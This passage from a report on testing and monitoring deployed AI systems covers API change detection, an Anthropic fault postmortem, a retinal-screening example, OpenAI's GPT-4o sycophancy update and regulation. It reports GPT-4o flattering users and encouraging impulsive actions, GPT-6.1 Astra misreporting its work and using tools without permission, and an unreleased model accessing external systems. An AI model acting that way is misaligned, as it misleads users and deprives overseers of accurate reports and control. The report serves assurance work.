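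The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. A provider can also block the method by refusing very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without log probabilities. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the reply varies even at temperature zero. A slight change in the model usually breaks the tie, and the reply is then the same every time. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all of five such prompts only about once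 in 1,000 attempts. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days and identified eight changes. Together AI's public log confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### Anthropic's three faults

A model can also get worse when nobody intended to change it. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what the company found.

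From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

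On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on some servers, and the setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

Around the same time, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had masked a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the hardware. Without it, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size and on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

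Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. These checks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

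Such a fault can be hard to detect from an average success rate. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. An evaluator would need nearly a million test tasks before the fault, and as many after it, for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 tasks in each period would be enough. In either case, the test requests must take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and that it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

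The detection methods described above would also have trouble detecting the routing error in its early stage. A monitor that sends one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once in five days, which would barely change the averages being compared. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a similar pattern, in which a provider secretly sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write, because partial substitution adds a few of these, while an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little.

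Some changes affect a product but not the endpoint it uses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three such changes in its coding products. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The underlying service for developers was unaffected, so a monitor on the endpoint would have found nothing. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

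### From an alarm to a task test

A test can detect a change without showing that it did any harm. Parasail's new hardware set off an alarm, for example, but nobody has shown that the answers became worse. Gao and colleagues compared distances between endpoints with differences in their accuracy on coding problems and found only a moderate relationship, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways.

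The shop therefore has to repeat its own task tests after an alarm. Suppose it has saved 400 refund requests with the correct decisions, and the chatbot used to get 380 of them right. If the chatbot now gets 379 right, the shop can probably keep using it. If it gets 365 right, and a request-by-request comparison shows 18 new errors and 3 old ones corrected, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The shop can then read the 18 failures and decide whether a new prompt would fix them or it needs another model.

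The 189 endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, so a shop that retested after each alarm of that size would do so only about once a year. But it has to save the chatbot's decision on every test request before anything changes, because the old model may no longer be available when the alarm comes.

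## How do the three methods fit into ongoing assurance?

Assurance depends on preparation, such as the shop saving its refund requests. Operators run their tests in a cycle, and each test leaves records that a later one needs.

### The assurance cycle

Before release, the developer and the buyer run input-output tests and stress tests. They keep the results and the input statistics as a baseline, release the system in stages and monitor it. They test again at each retest trigger, which is an event or threshold they fixed in advance. They then keep the system, restrict its use, roll it back to an earlier version or have it retrained. A retrained system must repeat the whole cycle.

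In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose such a cycle for the US Department of Defense, with phases for preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. They argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on the work that maintains it, including revalidation at intervals or after particular events, so a certificate without a monitoring plan would not qualify, however good the original tests were.

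Suppose the retinal clinic photographs 10,000 eyes a year, of which 1,000 are diseased. Before release, the model flags 372 of 400 diseased eyes in the test set and stays within the agreed limit on blurred photographs. The health service saves these photographs, the model's output for each one and the version number of every component. It also records figures it can track without grading, such as image file size, the share of photographs the software rejects and the share of eyes it flags.

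The release begins with shadow running. The software processes each day's photographs, but nobody in the clinic sees the results, and human graders make every decision. Errors in the software therefore can't harm patients, and its alerts can't affect outcomes, which avoids the bias that arises when a sepsis alert prevents the illness it predicted. But shadow running can't show how staff will behave once they see the results, for example whether they will stop questioning doubtful ones.

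The service then uses the results for one patient in ten. If an undiscovered fault would cause 60 extra missed eyes a year in full use, a month at this stage causes half an extra missed eye on average. But rare faults are hard to find with so few patients. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one photograph in 1,000 requires about 3,000 photographs, which the clinic would need three years to collect from a tenth of its patients. If a chatbot receives a million requests a day, its operator can collect 10,000 a day from 1% of them and will soon have examples of most faults, though somebody still has to notice them.

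### A trigger and a decision

The health service writes down its retest triggers before release:

- a change to the model, the camera, the definition of disease or the software that stores and exports photographs;
- a change in the size or format of the image files, or twice the usual share of rejected photographs for a week;
- six or more missed eyes in a graded sample of 200 unflagged ones;
- a single "no referral" for a photograph in which no retina is visible;
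- twelve months since the last full test.

Seven months after release, a technician installs a security upgrade to the clinic's image-management software over a weekend and doesn't tell the screening team. The upgrade changes the resolution of exported images, as did a real one that Ong and colleagues described. On Monday morning an automatic check finds that the files are half their usual width. The clinic sends the day's photographs to human graders and starts a retest.

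Staff export the 400 saved photographs through the upgraded software and run the model on them. It now flags 348, or 87%, which is below the required 90%. It misses 28 eyes it used to flag and flags 4 it used to miss. If the upgrade made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 50,000 tests. In normal use, the six-point fall would mean 60 more missed eyes a year.

The service can't keep the system as it is. Removing the upgrade would restore the old sensitivity but reopen the security hole. Retraining the model on smaller images would take months and require new stress tests. The service suspends the software and has people grade every photograph until the supplier restores the old export setting. The fix takes three weeks, during which people grade about 580 photographs. The model then flags the same 372 eyes it flagged before release, and the clinic starts using it again.

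The saved photographs showed within a day that the change in file size mattered. If the developer had drawn a severity curve for image resolution before release, the clinic would have had a rough answer sooner.

| Method | Question it answers | Evidence it produces | Blind spot | What covers the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output test | Does the system meet the requirement on inputs like those in use? | A success rate with a margin of error | Conditions missing from the test set, and anything that changes later | Stress tests and drift evaluations |
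| Stress test | Does performance hold up in difficult or unfamiliar conditions? | Results for each condition, severity curves, individual failures | How common the conditions are, and hazards that nobody listed | Records of use, automated searches, incident reports |
| Drift evaluation | Does the system still perform as it did at release? | Repeated comparisons with the baseline | Faults that the system already had at release | Tests before release, and graded samples of live cases |

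A drift evaluation will not detect that a model has always missed one kind of damage, because the baseline has the same fault. None of the three methods reveals a badly chosen requirement either.

### The assurance case

After testing, an operator still has to explain why the results justify using the system, and an assurance case provides that explanation. Kapusta and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. For the retinal system, the central claim might be that it catches at least 90% of the diseased eyes in this clinic, which depends on several premises.

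| Premise | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 90% of the diseased eyes in the test photographs and others like them | It flagged 372 of 400 | A new version of the model |
| The test photographs resemble those that reach the model in the clinic | The cameras, file formats and patients match | A new camera, or the export upgrade |
| The labels identify the eyes that need referral | Specialists applied the current definition | A wider definition of disease |
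| Patients with unreadable photographs are not sent home | Stress tests of the rejection step, and clinic records | Staff who stop referring these patients |

After the upgrade, the test result of 372 flagged eyes out of 400 still stands, but the second premise no longer holds, so the result no longer supports the claim about the clinic. Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. The claim may still be true, since the model might also work on smaller images, but the operator needs new evidence before relying on that claim again.

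Writing out the premises also shows how much testing to repeat. The upgrade requires a new run on the saved photographs. If the health service widens its definition of disease, specialists must first relabel the photographs, because rerunning the model with the old labels would give the same 93% without testing it against the new definition.

The main danger is that people write the argument to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, the older document on which assurance cases are modelled. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the safety case missed the dangers it should have identified.

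An outside reviewer can reduce this risk. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which outsiders interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and examine how the system was built and how it performs. At the clinic, reviewers might ask who reads the Monday alarm and whether that person may switch the software off. The team tried the process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and interviewed six experts. The team found problems specific to each system, but the study does not try to show that better processes lead to better results.

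### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of the cycle in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update still went wrong. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Before each one, it ran safety evaluations and offline evaluations, which are input-output tests on fixed datasets. Experienced staff also talked to the new model in what they called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

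The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please the user).

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though its published specification for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because users had liked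 it.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

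The A/B test was a staged release, and it failed because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of user ratings that had helped train it. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in that test, no matter how many users took part. The later stages of the cycle worked better. OpenAI was watching early use and had kept the old version available, so most users had the faulty model for days rather than months.

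The warning from OpenAI's testers may look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, because they may also have had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers object to 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. An objection then raises the chance of harm from 10% to about 31%. That would justify delaying the update for a few days to find out what felt wrong and write a test for it, but not cancelling every update that a tester dislikes.

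OpenAI changed its process along these lines. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from people's impressions and A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional trial phase for users to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

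### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in its alignment tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal, 28 September). The company had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

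Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

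This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour and a baseline. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) describes its release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users within days. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the model before it at staying within its authorised scope, so it could see that the next version was worse at this before any customer used it. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's release checks included no sycophancy score for the old GPT-4o, so it could not have noticed that the new score was worse.

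The two decisions don't prove that OpenAI's checks now catch most problems. An agent that uses tools without permission is a more obvious reason to stop than a chatbot whose manner feels slightly off, and favourable results would have been harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a clarification added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The comparison also depends on the predecessor, so if each version is slightly worse than the last, every release can pass while the total decline grows. A developer therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard.

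### What laws and policies require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and systems used in hiring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It gives no numerical threshold, but the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to plan how it will monitor the system after release, and to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

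These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have the system's conformity with the Act assessed again. This requirement does not apply to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

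The FDA uses a similar idea for medical software in the United States. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of the retinal model could, for example, plan to retrain it for a second camera, provided the retrained model flags at least 90% of diseased eyes in a new test set. Extending the model to another eye disease would normally need a separate application.

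Such a plan sets the test and the threshold before anyone has seen the new model, which makes a poor result harder to excuse. But it covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. The manufacturer had no part in the weekend upgrade, so the clinic would not have learned of it from the plan.

Guidance for banks puts more of the work on the user. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7 in 2011, mainly for statistical models used in lending and trading. It told banks to check the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. The people doing this checking had to be independent of the developers. The guidance also covered purchased models, so a bank could not rely on the seller's tests alone. In October 2025 the OCC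 told smaller banks that it did not expect a full validation of every model each year, and that the frequency should depend on the risk.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have set many of their own triggers for reassessing models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

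Law now influences these policies. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk are asked to define trigger points for lighter evaluations, based for instance on time, training compute or user access. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it explains how its practices meet the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The new framework uses the compute thresholds in the law, while the company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

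Triggers based on compute suit dangerous abilities that tend to grow with the scale of training, but they are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The GPT-4o update was one of a series of modest adjustments to an existing model, so a trigger set at a fourfold increase in compute would not have caught it. An incident can also prompt an unscheduled review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

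### Missing baselines, answers and standards

Operators have little agreed guidance on how to carry out these duties. The NIST monitoring report by Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and the workshops mentioned earlier.

Some participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They wanted "deviation thresholds", which would specify how large a departure from the baseline should lead to a review. Without a baseline, the retinal clinic could have noticed the smaller files but not the fall from 372 eyes to 348. The participants also lacked good sets of correct answers.

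Standards for monitoring are also missing. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others did not know what an operator should do after finding an anomaly. The report lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. Part of the difficulty is that the right measurements depend on the use, so a file-size check that helps in an eye clinic would be pointless for a refund chatbot.

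Participants said that customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. Without agreed standards, two companies could both comply with a monitoring duty such as the one in Article 72 while doing very different amounts of checking.

### How often is it worth checking?

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that AI systems need to be evaluated repeatedly. They regard a single good result as weak evidence and good results sustained over several weeks as much stronger. They also say that failures caused by too little evaluation consistently cost more than the evaluation would have, but their summary includes no figures, and they work for a technology consultancy.

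How often to check depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a delay causes. Suppose three specialists each grade a sample of 200 unflagged photographs at a minute per photograph, which takes ten hours of their combined time. The clinic wants to detect a fault as serious as the unnoticed change in the definition of disease, which led to 350 extra missed eyes a year. If the fault can begin at any time and the next sample reveals it, it lasts on average for half the interval between samples.

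| Interval between samples | Grading hours per year | Extra missed eyes before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 120 | 15 |
| 3 months | 40 | 44 |
| 12 months | 10 | 175 |

Sampling quarterly instead of yearly takes 30 more hours a year and prevents 131 missed eyes each time such a fault occurs. Sampling monthly instead of quarterly takes another 80 hours a year and prevents only 29 more.

To choose an interval *T*, in years, the clinic can add the two costs. If a sample costs *c*, serious faults begin *λ* times a year, and an undetected fault does harm at a rate of *h* a year, the yearly cost is

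*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2.

This is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λh*)).

The effort of a check and the harm from an undetected fault have to be measured in the same unit. Suppose the health service would spend five hours of specialist time to prevent one missed eye. Then *h* is 350 × 5, or 1,750 hours a year. If the service expects one serious fault in five years, *λ* is 0.2 and *T* is 0.24 years, or just under three months. Nobody knows *λ* well, but *T* depends on its square root, so errors in *λ* have less effect: if faults were four times as common, the best interval would be half as long.

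The formula also implies different intervals for different checks. An automatic check of file sizes takes almost no effort, so the clinic can run it every day. A full set of stress tests may take weeks, so it makes more sense to repeat them after a relevant change. The formula doesn't account for false alarms, which become more common as checks become more frequent.

Evidence goes out of date when something changes, so a test's age is only a rough guide to whether its result still holds. The technician's upgrade made a two-day-old result for the retinal model useless, although a two-year-old result may still hold if the model, camera and patients are the same. Regularly scheduled tests are a precaution against changes that nobody noticed.

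The models behind language-model products change quickly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. A shop that adopted every new model would have to repeat its refund tests each time. It could instead keep a dated version for as long as the provider offers it and test a replacement only when the likely improvement is worth the work. It would still have to monitor the endpoint and finish testing the replacement before the provider withdraws the old version.
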